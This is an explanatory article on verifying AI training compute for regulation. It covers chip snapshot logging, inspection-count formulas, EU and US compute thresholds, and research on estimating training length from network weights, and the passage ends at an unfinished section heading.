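# Telling whether an AI chip took part in a small or a large training run, and proving short use

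## Chips, weight shards and the size of a training run

Developers train the largest neural networks on thousands of specialised chips, which work together on one job for weeks or months. Several laws now impose duties when a model's training exceeds a set amount of computation, and researchers have proposed ways for a government or an international body to check how much a developer used. In some of these proposals, an inspector would examine what an individual chip held in memory at some past moment, typically a piece of a neural network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and try to establish what job the chip was doing. But such a piece can look the same whether the chip was one of eight training together or one of twenty thousand.

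*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a design in which each chip occasionally saves a copy of the weights in its memory. The chip's owner must later supply a matching training transcript, a record of the settings, data and intermediate weights that led to the saved copy. Shavit notes the difficulty in a footnote. Owners must supply a transcript for every run that an inspected chip took part in, however small, because without it the inspector cannot tell whether the weights came from a large run or a small one. Shavit left to future work other ways of proving that a chip was "only involved in a short training run".

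Because nobody knows in advance which chips an inspector will pick, a university group with eight chips would have to keep the same kind of records as a company with a hundred thousand. It is an open question whether the group could show in a less burdensome way that its chips did only small work.

### How many chips train one model

Training repeats one step many times, thousands or millions in a large run. In the forward pass, the network processes a batch of examples and produces outputs, and a loss function scores how wrong they are. In the backward pass, the chips compute the gradient, which shows how much, and in which direction, a small change to each weight would change that score. A rule called the optimiser then uses the gradient to adjust every weight slightly.

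A large model does not fit on one chip. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A common version of Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the weights alone would fill 25 of them. Developers therefore split the model into weight shards and place one on each chip. Shavit describes a shard as a list of millions or billions of numbers. These numbers change after every training step.

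Large training runs usually combine several ways of dividing the work among chips. Tensor parallelism splits individual layers of the network across chips. Each chip multiplies the incoming data by its own part of the layer, and the chips exchange partial results before the next layer can start. In data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a complete copy of the model and process different examples. At the end of each step, the groups average their gradients so that every copy receives the same update.

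Suppose eight chips split one copy of a model between them, and a thousand such groups train the model together. Each shard then sits in the memory of a thousand of the 8,000 chips. Another owner might train a model of the same design on only eight chips, and its shards would have the same size and layout.

All this exchange requires fast links. Shavit gives a link speed of 900 gigabytes per second for the H100 and 64 for the RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. He treats this gap as the main difference between data-centre and consumer chips. Training over slow links is possible, but it is substantially slower and more expensive.

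During training, chips store the optimiser's state as well as the weights. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. These averages affect the next update, so anyone who wants to resume or repeat a run needs them too. Developers periodically save the full weights and optimiser state as a checkpoint, which can take up terabytes for a large model. If a machine fails, they restart from the last checkpoint. They can also restart on different chips or months later, so one training run can span several jobs and clusters.

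Finding part of a large model on a chip does not show that the chip trained anything. Inference, the use of a finished model to produce outputs, involves only forward passes and leaves the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning uses the same kind of step as other training but starts from existing weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes only a small added component called an adapter and leaves the large base model fixed. If a laboratory downloads a large open model and adapts it for a week, its chips hold weight shards that took an enormous amount of computation to produce, nearly all of it on somebody else's machines.

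### Small runs, short runs and short use

The usual measure of a run's size is training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. It equals the number of chips, times how long they ran, times the speed they achieved. Achieved speed is well below the peak speed on the specification sheet, so the calculation uses peak speed multiplied by a utilisation rate.

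The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives two methods for estimating training compute, with worked examples. The first multiplies chip-hours by the chip's peak speed and its utilisation. A language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, at a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, used about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The second method, for large language models of the standard design, multiplies the number of weights by the number of training tokens (word fragments) and then by six. A model with 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion tokens used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP by this method. Neither method works from a single shard, because the first needs the number of chips and the second needs the size of the whole model and the amount of data.

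Shavit defines a large-scale run as one that uses more than H FLOP, where H is a threshold the parties have agreed on. A small run stays below H in total across all its chips. People often call a small run "short", as Shavit does in his footnote, but a run's duration also depends on how many chips it uses, so a large run can pass H in days and a small one can last for months. The time one chip spends on a run can also differ from the run's duration, since an operator can move chips in and out while the run continues.

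The following cases show how much these can differ. They are calculated for H100s at the speed in the Commission's example, with H set to 10^25 FLOP, the main European threshold.

| Case | Chips in the run | Length of the run | Compute of the whole run | Compute on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small run that lasts long | 8 | 90 days | 3.1 × 10^22 | 3.8 × 10^21 |
| Large run that is over quickly | 25,000 | 10 days | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.3 × 10^20 |
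| One chip that joins the large run for a day | 25,000 | 10 days | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.3 × 10^19 |

A chip in the small run did nine times as much work as a chip that was used throughout the large one. So evidence that a chip was busy only briefly, or did little arithmetic, does not show that its owner kept to small runs. To be useful for enforcing a compute threshold H, proof of short use has to show that everything the chip did in a given period belonged to runs below H.

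At the same rate, an H100 working alone would need about 640 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. A chip's speed would therefore be enough to show that it took no part in a large training run, but only if a verifier could be sure that the chip had exchanged nothing with other chips and had not continued anyone else's run. Most of the difficulty lies in establishing those two conditions.

### The thresholds in law

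Legislators use training compute because it is a rough guide to what a model can do and because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. Recital 111 of the European Union's AI Act describes it as one of the relevant approximations for a model's capabilities. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which makes it a model with systemic risk. Its provider must then assess and reduce those risks. The European Commission also uses a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which a model that generates language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose.

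According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold is ten times the EU's main one. Only California's law is in effect, since January 2026. Tam (2026) reports in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that New York's takes effect in January 2027 and that federal bills on the subject have not passed. Most of the Illinois provisions also start in January 2027.

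These numbers may change, so a method of proof that works at only one value of H would be of limited use. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the European threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite requests from experts and governments.

The law partly determines which compute counts towards the total. The European Commission (2025) includes compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples the provider later discards. It excludes evaluations, failed experiments whose results the provider discards, and repeating intermediate calculations to save memory. A meter that counted every operation on a chip would include the excluded work too, so someone would have to interpret its reading before comparing it with the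 legal figure.

The rules also cover models built on earlier ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Illinois total includes the original training run and any material modifications to a preceding model. The European guidelines also count the compute used to produce any weights that a provider merges or starts from. Splitting a long run into a chain of jobs, each continuing from the last one's weights, therefore doesn't reduce the compute that legally counts. But an inspector who sees one job at a time may still mistake each for a small run.

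In all of these jurisdictions, developers count their own training compute. European providers must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold and must keep records of how they made their estimate, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The estimate must be accurate to within 30% in the provider's own best judgement. The Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), but it can fine a provider only after someone has found a violation. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026) that enforcement rests on self-reporting because no technical means of verifying training yet exists.

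Illinois goes further than the others and will require annual independent third-party audits from 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a shift from transparency to verification. But the audits apply to large developers that the law already covers. A developer whose own estimate was below 10^26 would presumably not commission one, so the audits do little to test the estimate that decides who is covered.

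### Prover and verifier

The research literature describes the problem as one between a prover and a verifier. The prover owns the chips and wants to show that it kept the rules. The verifier wants to detect violations with high probability and can require the prover to take certain actions, such as disclosing information about a run. Shavit assumes that the prover would break the rules if it stood to benefit and could still appear compliant. In a domestic setting, the prover is a company and the verifier is a regulator that can impose penalties and demand records. Between states, the verifier may be a rival government or an international body, and the prover may have the resources of a national hacking agency.

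*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's task into checking that the prover's declared uses of compute took place as described and checking that there were no large undeclared uses. Proof of short use is relevant to both checks. If a prover declares that a group of chips did only small jobs, the verifier needs some assurance that the chips did not also contribute to a large undeclared run.

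Provers have good reasons not to show the verifier everything, even though that would be the simplest check. A company's model weights, training data and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which governs how far each update moves the weights) are among its most valuable secrets, and a state would be reluctant to show a rival what it is training. Shavit therefore has provers hand over only hashes at first. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that reveals nothing useful about the contents but would change if anyone altered them. The prover reveals the underlying records only on an isolated set of computers that both parties trust. This protects the secrets, but somebody has to build and run those computers, and the prover has to keep the records until the verifier asks for them.

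### Why exemptions need evidence

Shavit expects the running costs of his system to grow roughly in line with the compute a prover uses, and says provers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%. For a school or a small laboratory, the fixed costs may matter more than the proportional ones. Somebody has to install the logging software, store the transcripts, keep old code working and answer the inspector's questions, and a group of three researchers has no compliance staff to do this. Shavit considers the burden prohibitive for education and small-scale research and would like to exempt a fraction of chips used for them. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to the use of thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller activities.

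There is a strong case for such exemptions on grounds of cost and privacy, and probably on political grounds too, since inspecting every university computer room would antagonize many people for little gain in safety. But if exemptions are granted on the owner's word, a prover could label chips as teaching equipment and use them together for a large run. Shavit accepts that, as long as some chips are exempt, the verifier can be sure only about the chips the prover has let it monitor.

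The same problem arises for work that doesn't involve neural networks. Data-centre chips also run climate models and other scientific simulations, which produce no training transcript, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to distinguish these jobs from training.

A workable proof of short use would let the verifier grant exemptions without relying on the chip owner's word. It would have to take less work than a full transcript, disclose no more, and remain reliable even if the owner lied. Shavit suggested that one option was to restrict the connections between exempt chips so that they could not take part in large-scale training. He did not work out how a verifier could confirm afterwards which chips an operator had connected to each other.

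## Why one shard or one chip's log does not show the size of the run

A verifier cannot calculate the size of a run from one chip unless it knows which chips worked together. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of an H100, completes 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP in 30 days of continuous work. A run on 8 such chips would total about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below every legal threshold described above, while a run on about 3,860 would reach 10^25 FLOP, the main European threshold, with each chip doing the same amount of work.

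A closer look at what the chip computes doesn't help much. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that large training runs and other AI workloads consist of the same basic arithmetic, so they are hard to tell apart at the level of a chip. For checks between states, they also give a low rating to judging a job by the number of chips assigned to it, because a single operator can present one large job as several small ones.

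### What a weight shard records

The values in a shard depend on all the training the model has had, on whichever chips it took place, so they don't show how much of that training a particular chip did. If a laboratory fine-tunes a downloaded model on 8 chips for a week, and the original training took 10^25 FLOP, the fine-tuning adds at most 5 × 10^21 FLOP, about 0.05% of the total. A chip used only for inference adds nothing. An inspector could mistake the fine-tuning chips or the inference chip for part of the large run. An inspector could also mistake a large run for a small one, because weights copied on the first day of a large run have had very little training and could equally well come from a small run.

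A shard is also only part of the model, and Shavit calls it useless to the verifier on its own, because the verifier knows neither the values of the other shards nor how many there are. Even the size of the complete model would not show how much compute the training took, because that also depends on the amount of training data. By the European Commission's second method, a model with 70 billion weights takes 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP to train on one billion tokens and 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion, but its shards are the same size in both cases.

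Still, a shard contains a lot of information. The run's settings, random seed and data order almost completely determine its values. Shavit points out that even if every number in a shard were rounded to a single bit, there would be far more than 2^1,000,000 possible shards, so an unrelated run would almost never produce the same one. If the owner supplies an account of the training, the verifier can test whether it leads to the shard, but there is no known way to work out the account from the shard.

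### How the snapshot scheme works

Shavit built his monitoring scheme on this property. The chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, briefly pauses the chip at random moments. It copies to the attached host computer the part of the chip's memory that holds the weights, and the owner keeps this copy in ordinary storage. The firmware also computes a hash of the copy. It either writes the hash to a part of the chip's memory that only the firmware can change, or signs the hash and sends it to a server the verifier trusts. If it uses the server, the chip can't resume until the server acknowledges receipt.

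The snapshots must be taken at random times, because an owner who knew when the next one was due could load false weights just beforehand. The owner can't substitute other weights later, because they would not match the hash.

The verifier then inspects a random selection of chips. An inspector checks that each chip's serial number matches the request, which also shows that the owner has not secretly sold the chip. The inspector reads the hashes and looks for signs of tampering with the logging mechanism. Shavit concedes that somebody with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security features, but he expects most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector would find. For each hash, the owner must produce a matching training transcript. Checking that this transcript is the true one requires a procedure that Shavit calls a Proof-of-Training-Transcript. He leaves the design of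 a secure and efficient version as an open problem.

Different training programs store the weights in different regions of memory, so the firmware needs a way to locate them before it can copy them. Shavit suggests logging the compiled program and the memory regions that the owner claims hold the weights. An analyst could later compare the compiled program with the source code. A more intrusive alternative would be to have a trusted server approve each program before the chip runs it.

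A verifier could not reliably tell which chips belong to the same run by comparing their hashes instead of using the transcripts. The weights change after every training step and each chip takes snapshots at its own random times, so two chips in the same run would usually log different versions. The verifier also could not tell from the hashes that two versions were similar, because changing a single number in a shard produces an unrelated hash.

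### How many chips to inspect

The verifier doesn't need to inspect every chip. A large run leaves snapshots on many chips, and one is enough to start an investigation. Shavit derives the number of inspections from the following quantities:

- H is the compute, in FLOP, above which a run counts as large.
- C is the number of chips the prover owns.
- a is the number of FLOP one chip performs per day.
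- T is the length of the run in days.
- T_m is the length of a monitoring period in days. The verifier wants to detect the run within this time of its end.
- f is the average number of snapshots a chip takes per day.
- p is the probability of detection the verifier wants.
- s is the number of chips it must inspect in each monitoring period.

A run of H FLOP that lasts T days needs at least H/(aT) chips, where a is the FLOP one chip can do per day. If the prover has C chips, the probability that a randomly drawn chip took part in the run is therefore at least H/(aTC). These minimums assume that the chips work at full speed and that the prover can divide the work perfectly. In practice the run would need more chips and would be easier to find.

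The selected chip must also have taken a snapshot during the run. Snapshots follow a Poisson process, which means that they occur independently of one another at a constant average rate. The probability of at least one in T_m days is 1 − e^(−f·T_m). Multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance that a single inspection finds evidence of the run:

q = (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·T_m))

All s inspections in one period miss with probability (1 − q)^s. The run spans T/T_m periods, so the verifier misses it altogether with probability (1 − q)^(s·T/T_m). This must be no greater than 1 − p. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − q), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the formula:

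s ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC))(1 − e^(−f·T_m))) × T_m/T

The guarantee applies only to runs of at least 2H FLOP. A snapshot from the first H FLOP of a run does not prove a violation, since the prover could have stopped training right after it. A run that goes only slightly past H has almost no time to produce a snapshot that does. In a run that reaches 2H, the second half is long enough for the formula to apply, and every snapshot from that half contains weights trained with more than H FLOP. Shavit suggests that missing a violation smaller than 2H may matter little, because models improve slowly with added compute. A verifier who disagrees can put half the intended threshold into the formula, but this requires about twice as many inspections.

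In one of Shavit's cases, H is 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and the prover owns 100,000 H100s. Each chip performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP per day and takes a snapshot every ten days on average. A year-long run of size H needs 314 chips, or 0.31% of the stock, and 95% of them will hold a snapshot after 30 days. One inspection therefore has a 0.3% chance of success. For a 90% chance of detection, the verifier needs about 63 inspections a month, or 771 a year. The figure of 771 uses T = 365 days and T_m = 30 days, although the caption of his table gives T as 30. Setting both to 30 gives about 758.

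The table covers three language models that existed when he wrote and three projections based on the training recipe of DeepMind's Chinchilla model. A dash means the prover would own too few chips to complete the run in a year.

| Model | H (FLOP) | H100s needed for one year | Inspections a year, 1,000 chips | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
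| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10^23 | 19 | 132 | 13,300 | 1,330,000 |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 82 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B (projected) | 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T (projected) | 1.27 × 10^26 | 4,030 | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| Chinchilla-10T (projected) | 1.3 × 10^28 | 412,000 | – | – | 58 |

For a given H, the verifier inspects a roughly constant share of the stock. It's also hard for a prover to avoid detection by changing how many chips it uses and for how long. According to Shavit, using fewer chips for longer lowers the probability of detection by less than 5%, even if the run takes a hundred times as long, because each chip is then exposed to more rounds of inspection. Using more chips for a shorter time raises the probability, because the number of snapshots depends on the run's total chip-time,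 and the same number is easier to find when spread over more chips.

Several owners could each contribute a few chips to a shared run, so that only a very small share of any one owner's chips took part. Shavit proposes treating all owners as a single prover. For runs of about 10^25 FLOP, he estimates that 232,000 chip inspections a year would be needed if there were 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

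These numbers look manageable, but they apply only to finding a chip from a large run. The calculation assumes that the verifier can recognise a snapshot from such a run, which it can do only with the transcript. If the university group's 8 chips were part of the stock of 100,000, an inspector would have only about a 6% chance of selecting at least one of them in a given year, but the group would still have to keep transcripts.

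### Gaps between snapshots

Random snapshots work well for catching a large run but poorly for clearing an individual chip. If a chip averages f snapshots a day, the probability that it leaves none in t days is e^(−ft). At 0.1 snapshots a day, this is 90% for one day, 50% for seven days and 5% for thirty. A verifier looking for a run on thousands of chips can tolerate such gaps. But if the owner of 8 chips wants to show that they did nothing else last week, each chip has an even chance of having an empty log for that week. A chip with one snapshot has a record of only a single moment in the week.

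More frequent snapshots would narrow the gaps. To reduce the chance of a day without a snapshot to 5%, a chip would have to take three a day, thirty times as many. The disruption depends on the size of the group, because chips that train together may all have to wait while one of them is frozen. A group of eight chips would be interrupted 24 times a day, and a run on 3,860 chips would be interrupted every seven or eight seconds.

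A verifier could perhaps use this by requiring frequent snapshots on exempt chips, which would hamper anyone who secretly combined them. But the owner has to keep the original weights as well as the hashes, and 24 copies of up to 80 gigabytes each can take nearly 2 terabytes a day. For a group of eight chips, the snapshots might well be more trouble than the transcripts they were meant to replace.

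### What a proof of short use must establish

To show that a chip worked only on runs below H, the owner has to account for the compute used to produce the weights, account for all of the chip's time, and rule out chained jobs.

The compute behind the weights includes the work of every chip that contributed to them, back to a random starting point or to a model whose history the verifier already knows. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that secure processors attach a receipt to each intermediate result, so that a verifier can add up the FLOP back to the random start without counting any twice. For the laboratory that fine-tunes a downloaded model, the total would be above 10^25 FLOP even though its own contribution was tiny. A proof would have to separate the laboratory's compute from that of the original training and show that its chips had no part in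 the latter.

Records need to cover all of the chip's time because an honest record of one job doesn't show what the chip did before or after it. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which an operator adds up its verified uses and shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. They point out that the declared and actual totals may differ even when the operator is honest. Chips repeat some calculations to save memory, so a run declared at 10^25 FLOP may have involved 1.5 × 10^25 operations, and a dishonest operator could try to hide other work in the difference.

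How much unexplained time is acceptable depends on how many chips are exempt and whether they could work together. Eight chips with a whole month unexplained could have done at most 2 × 10^22 FLOP. If 5% of the month is unexplained across 100,000 exempt chips, the gaps add up to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for a large run if the owners could combine them. A standard that seems strict for one laboratory may therefore be too loose for all the exempt chips in a country.

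It is also hard to tell from outside the chip how much work it did. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) concludes from measurements on Nvidia A100 chips that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computation.

Chained jobs are small jobs that each continue from the weights the previous one produced. An operator with 1,000 chips at the speed used above completes 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days, about a quarter of the European threshold. After four such jobs, the model has had more than 10^25 FLOP of training. Shavit foresaw that a prover might report one long run as several short ones and claim that each was "initialized" where the last one ended. He proposes requiring every run to start from weights produced by a known random-number generator and a short seed, so that the verifier can reproduce the starting point. Scher and Thiergart consider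 this feasible within a year and add that it may also be necessary to randomise the order of the training data in a way the verifier can check.

The rule would hurt small users, who do a lot of fine-tuning and could no longer start from an existing model. An exception for published models would help if the verifier knew how much compute had gone into each. Even so, a proof about one job cannot show what will happen to its final weights. The verifier would discover a chain only when it examined the job that took the total past H, and it might never see that job if it ran on an unmonitored chip.

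### Later judgements of on-chip logging

Scher and Thiergart rate on-chip weight logging as moderately feasible and estimate that it would take one to five years to develop. They are more optimistic about a registry of transcripts kept by the data-centre operator, which they think could be ready in less than a year. Logs from individual chips would make such a registry harder to falsify, and they think logging is probably worth attempting even on existing chips.

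Baker and colleagues are more cautious about features built into chips. They accept that these features give the clearest view of what a chip does, since every other technical method has to infer this from outside. But the same chip must then both do the customer's work and check it, and better security can mean slower chips or later releases. They note that individual researchers with small budgets have broken the hardware security of leading companies, and that manufacturers typically cannot fix a hardware flaw after making the chip. If existing chips proved too insecure, their owners would have to replace them, and 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

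Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) rates twenty mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It places Shavit's proposal to check sampled chip logs against transcripts, published three years earlier, under "requires R&D", the category for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for international agreements, four of which still include on-chip checks. They argue that a lower compute threshold makes enforcement more expensive but does not in itself weaken the monitoring of declared chips, because the verifier monitors each chip individually. This is reasonable for a system that watches every chip continuously, but less convincing for one that relies on random inspections, because the number of inspections needed is roughly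 inversely proportional to H. With 100,000 chips and Shavit's other settings, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP requires about 760 inspections a year. The European Commission's lower threshold of 10^23 requires about 76,000, or roughly three a year for every four chips.

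## Experiments that read training history from weights

An inspector who could estimate from a shard how much training produced it would need far fewer transcripts. Machine-learning researchers have tried related tasks for purposes such as understanding how training works or finding out what a published model reveals about its data. They train many small networks under known conditions, then train a second model, a predictor, to recover those conditions from the weights.

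A shard reflects the history of the weights, not of the chip, so even a perfect predictor could only give the compute that had gone into the weights by the time of the snapshot. That would still help, because a figure above the threshold H would call for an explanation if the owner had declared the chip exempt.

### Accuracy and settings

In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained 120,000 convolutional networks, which recognise images by sliding small filters across them. Each network had 4,970 weights, and the team trained each one on one of four standard image datasets. They varied seven settings, including the optimiser, the learning rate and the share of the training images used. Their predictors then used only a network's weights to estimate how accurately it classified new images.

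They scored the predictors with R², which compares a predictor's squared errors with those of always guessing the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

A perfect predictor scores 1, one that always guesses the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. A predictor given only 56 summary numbers, such as the mean and variance of the weights in each layer, scored between 0.984 and 0.993. Predictors given the weights of just one layer scored between 0.895 and 0.989. The single-layer result is encouraging for an inspector who has only part of a model.

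However, accuracy is a poor measure of how long a network trained. All 120,000 networks trained for 86 epochs (passes through their training data), yet on one of the datasets their accuracy ranged from about 10% (chance level) to 56%.

The predictors still worked to some extent on unfamiliar networks. Unterthiner and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the predictor ranks the networks perfectly and about 0 if it ranks them at random. τ was between 0.85 and 0.93 for new networks trained on the same dataset as the predictor's examples, and between 0.60 and 0.80 for networks trained on a different dataset. It fell to between 0.28 and 0.59 on 216 ResNets, which are larger and have a different design.

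*Classifying the classifier* (Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues, 2020) is closer to an inspector's situation. Some of its predictors were given only 5,000 consecutive weights from a random place in a network, and no information about the network's design. The team trained 16,000 convolutional networks with 20,000 to 390,000 weights each and saved 20 snapshots of every run. On average, 5,000 weights made up about 5% of a network. An inspector's share of a trillion-weight model would be similar, because one H100 holds at most 4% of the weights.

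The predictors had to identify the settings of the training run. The initialisation method (the rule for choosing the random starting weights) was the easiest to identify from a fragment of the weights, followed by the activation function (the formula each neuron applies to its input) and the optimiser. The dataset was harder to identify. Predictors given all of a network's weights did fairly well on every setting the team tested except batch size, the number of examples processed in each step. Batch size matters here because a run's compute is the number of steps times the batch size times the compute per example.

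Eilertsen and colleagues found that their predictor identified the initialisation method less accurately as training went on, and that accuracy fell fastest in the first and last layers. The method was still easy to detect at the end of training. The researchers did not try to predict how far training had progressed, although their snapshots would have allowed it.

### Predicting the epoch

Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021), in *Hyper-Representations*, saved networks after successive epochs and trained predictors to estimate from the weights how many epochs each network had completed. They put all snapshots of a given network in either the predictor's training set or its test set, so the predictor could not succeed by recognising a network it had already seen.

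The table gives the best result for each type of collection. The random seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits, and the Tetris images are four-by-four pictures the team made as a toy example.

| Collection | Networks | Weights in each | What varied between networks | Best R² for the epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
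| Tetris images | 1,000 | 100 | Seed only | 97% |
| Tetris images | 2,900 | 100 | Seed and three settings | 17% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 2,464 | Seed only | 98% |
| MNIST | About 1,280 | 2,464 | Seed and several settings | 10% |
| Four image datasets, networks from Unterthiner and colleagues | About 30,000 per dataset | 4,970 | Seven settings | 50–53% |

The MNIST networks with 2,464 weights trained for 25 epochs. If the snapshots are spread evenly over this period, an R² of 98% corresponds to a typical error of about one epoch, and an R² of 10% to an error of nearly seven epochs, which is hardly better than always guessing the middle epoch.

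So a predictor can date a snapshot very well if it has seen many other networks trained in exactly the same way, but much less well when the settings vary. An inspector would face the harder case, since the owner chooses the settings and may keep them secret. The middling result for the 30,000-network collections may also be too optimistic, because Schürholt and colleagues report that these networks shared a fixed seed and suspect that this creates shortcuts a predictor can use.

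They also tested predictors trained on MNIST networks on networks of the same design trained on other datasets. With simple statistics of each layer as input, R² was 32% on new MNIST networks and between 13% and 28% on the others. With the raw weights as input, it fell from 22% on MNIST to between −22% and −65% on the others. Ranking accuracy fell less. With layer statistics, Kendall's τ was 0.47 on MNIST and between 0.41 and 0.46 on the others. The predictors could still rank networks by training length to some extent, but they gave poor estimates of the length itself, and a legal threshold requires an absolute figure.

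Another target, the share of the training images used in a run, comes close to the quantity an inspector wants. In the collections from Unterthiner and colleagues, every network had the same design and trained for the same number of epochs, so a run's total compute was proportional to this share. Schürholt and colleagues predicted the share from the weights with an R² between 16% and 35%, which reduces the typical error by only 8% to 20% compared with always guessing the average.

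### Distance from the starting point

Other researchers have looked for a simple quantity that grows with training. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, followed the distance between a network's current weights and its starting weights. They found that it increased with the logarithm of the number of steps:

‖w_t − w_0‖ ≈ c · log t

Here w_0 stands for the starting weights, w_t for the weights after t steps, and c for a constant that depends on how the network is trained. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the weights. Hoffer and colleagues observed this early in training, while the learning rate was high, mostly in a 44-layer image network.

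They explain the slow growth by comparing training to a random walk over hilly ground. On flat ground, a random walker's distance from the start grows with the square root of time. On hilly ground, the walker has to cross ever higher barriers to get further away, and the time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height. In the model they borrow from physics, the expected squared distance grows as (log t)^(4/α), where α describes how fast the height differences increase with distance. Their measurements fit α = 2, which gives the formula above.

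The distance is a poor measure of how long training ran because it grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Between step 100,000 and step 200,000, it increases by only 6%. If the inspector's value for c is 10% too low, the inspector would estimate about 360,000 steps for a run of 100,000.

The constant c also varies widely. Hoffer and colleagues found that it depended on the batch size and was highest for batches of 128 examples. They show that the variance of the random part of each step is proportional to η²/M, where η is the learning rate and M the batch size. Doubling the learning rate therefore spreads the weights as much as cutting the batch to a quarter. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, reports that weights trained with small batches ended 3 to 10 times further from their starting point than weights trained with large ones. Developers of large models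 use large batches to keep thousands of chips busy, so the weights from a large run might even be closer to their starting point than those from a small one.

The training data also affects the distance. *Generalization in Deep Networks* (2019) describes experiments on small image networks in which the distance grew when some of the training labels were wrong, and grew more when the training set was larger. Making the network wider mostly left the distance unchanged or reduced it.

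Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, causes a further problem. In its simplest form, with decay strength λ and gradient g_t, the update is:

w_(t+1) = (1 − ηλ) · w_t − η · g_t

Weight decay multiplies the starting weights' contribution by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength, so about e^(−ηλt) of it remains after t steps. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay strength of 0.1, 5% remains after 100,000 steps. From then on, the starting point has almost no influence on the weights, and the distance from it no longer indicates how long training has lasted.

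An inspector with a single shard can't calculate how far its weights have moved without the starting weights. Requiring every run to start from a known seed would supply them, provided that the owner correctly declared the seed and the shard's position in the model. Squared distances add up across shards, so one shard gives its own part of the total. But the fading initialisation traces in Eilertsen's experiment suggest that some layers move faster than others, so the inspector would also have to know which layer the shard came from.

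### Norms and singular values

The norm of the weights, their distance from zero, can be measured without the exact starting point. If training moves the weights in directions unrelated to where they started, then:

‖w_t‖² ≈ ‖w_0‖² + ‖w_t − w_0‖²

The initialisation method roughly determines the size of the first term on the right, so an inspector who knew the method could use the norm to estimate the distance. Weight decay also makes this estimate unreliable, because it reduces the norm while training continues, so a low norm could mean either little training or strong decay.

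Singular values give more detail than the norm. A layer's weights form a matrix W, which stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and the singular values σ_1, σ_2, … are those amounts. Their squares add up to the squared norm of the matrix, so they show how the norm is divided among directions. In a large random matrix with m rows and n columns, whose entries are independent with standard deviation s, nearly all singular values lie between s·|√m − √n| and s·(√m + √n). Values well outside this range are a sign of training, and an inspector can recognise them by knowing s, without having the starting weights.

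Martin and Mahoney studied the distribution of these values in trained networks, including much larger models than the other studies covered. According to Unterthiner and colleagues, Martin and Mahoney found that statistics derived from the weight matrices correlate well with the performance of leading vision and language models. But performance depends on the data and the training method as well as on compute. A higher learning rate may also enlarge the singular values, and weight decay shrinks them.

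Calculating the singular values requires the whole matrix, but tensor parallelism leaves each chip with only some of its rows or columns. The singular values of such a slice cannot exceed the corresponding values of the full matrix, so they give the inspector lower bounds on those values. The gap between the bounds and the true values depends on the parts stored on other chips.

### Dataset size from adapters

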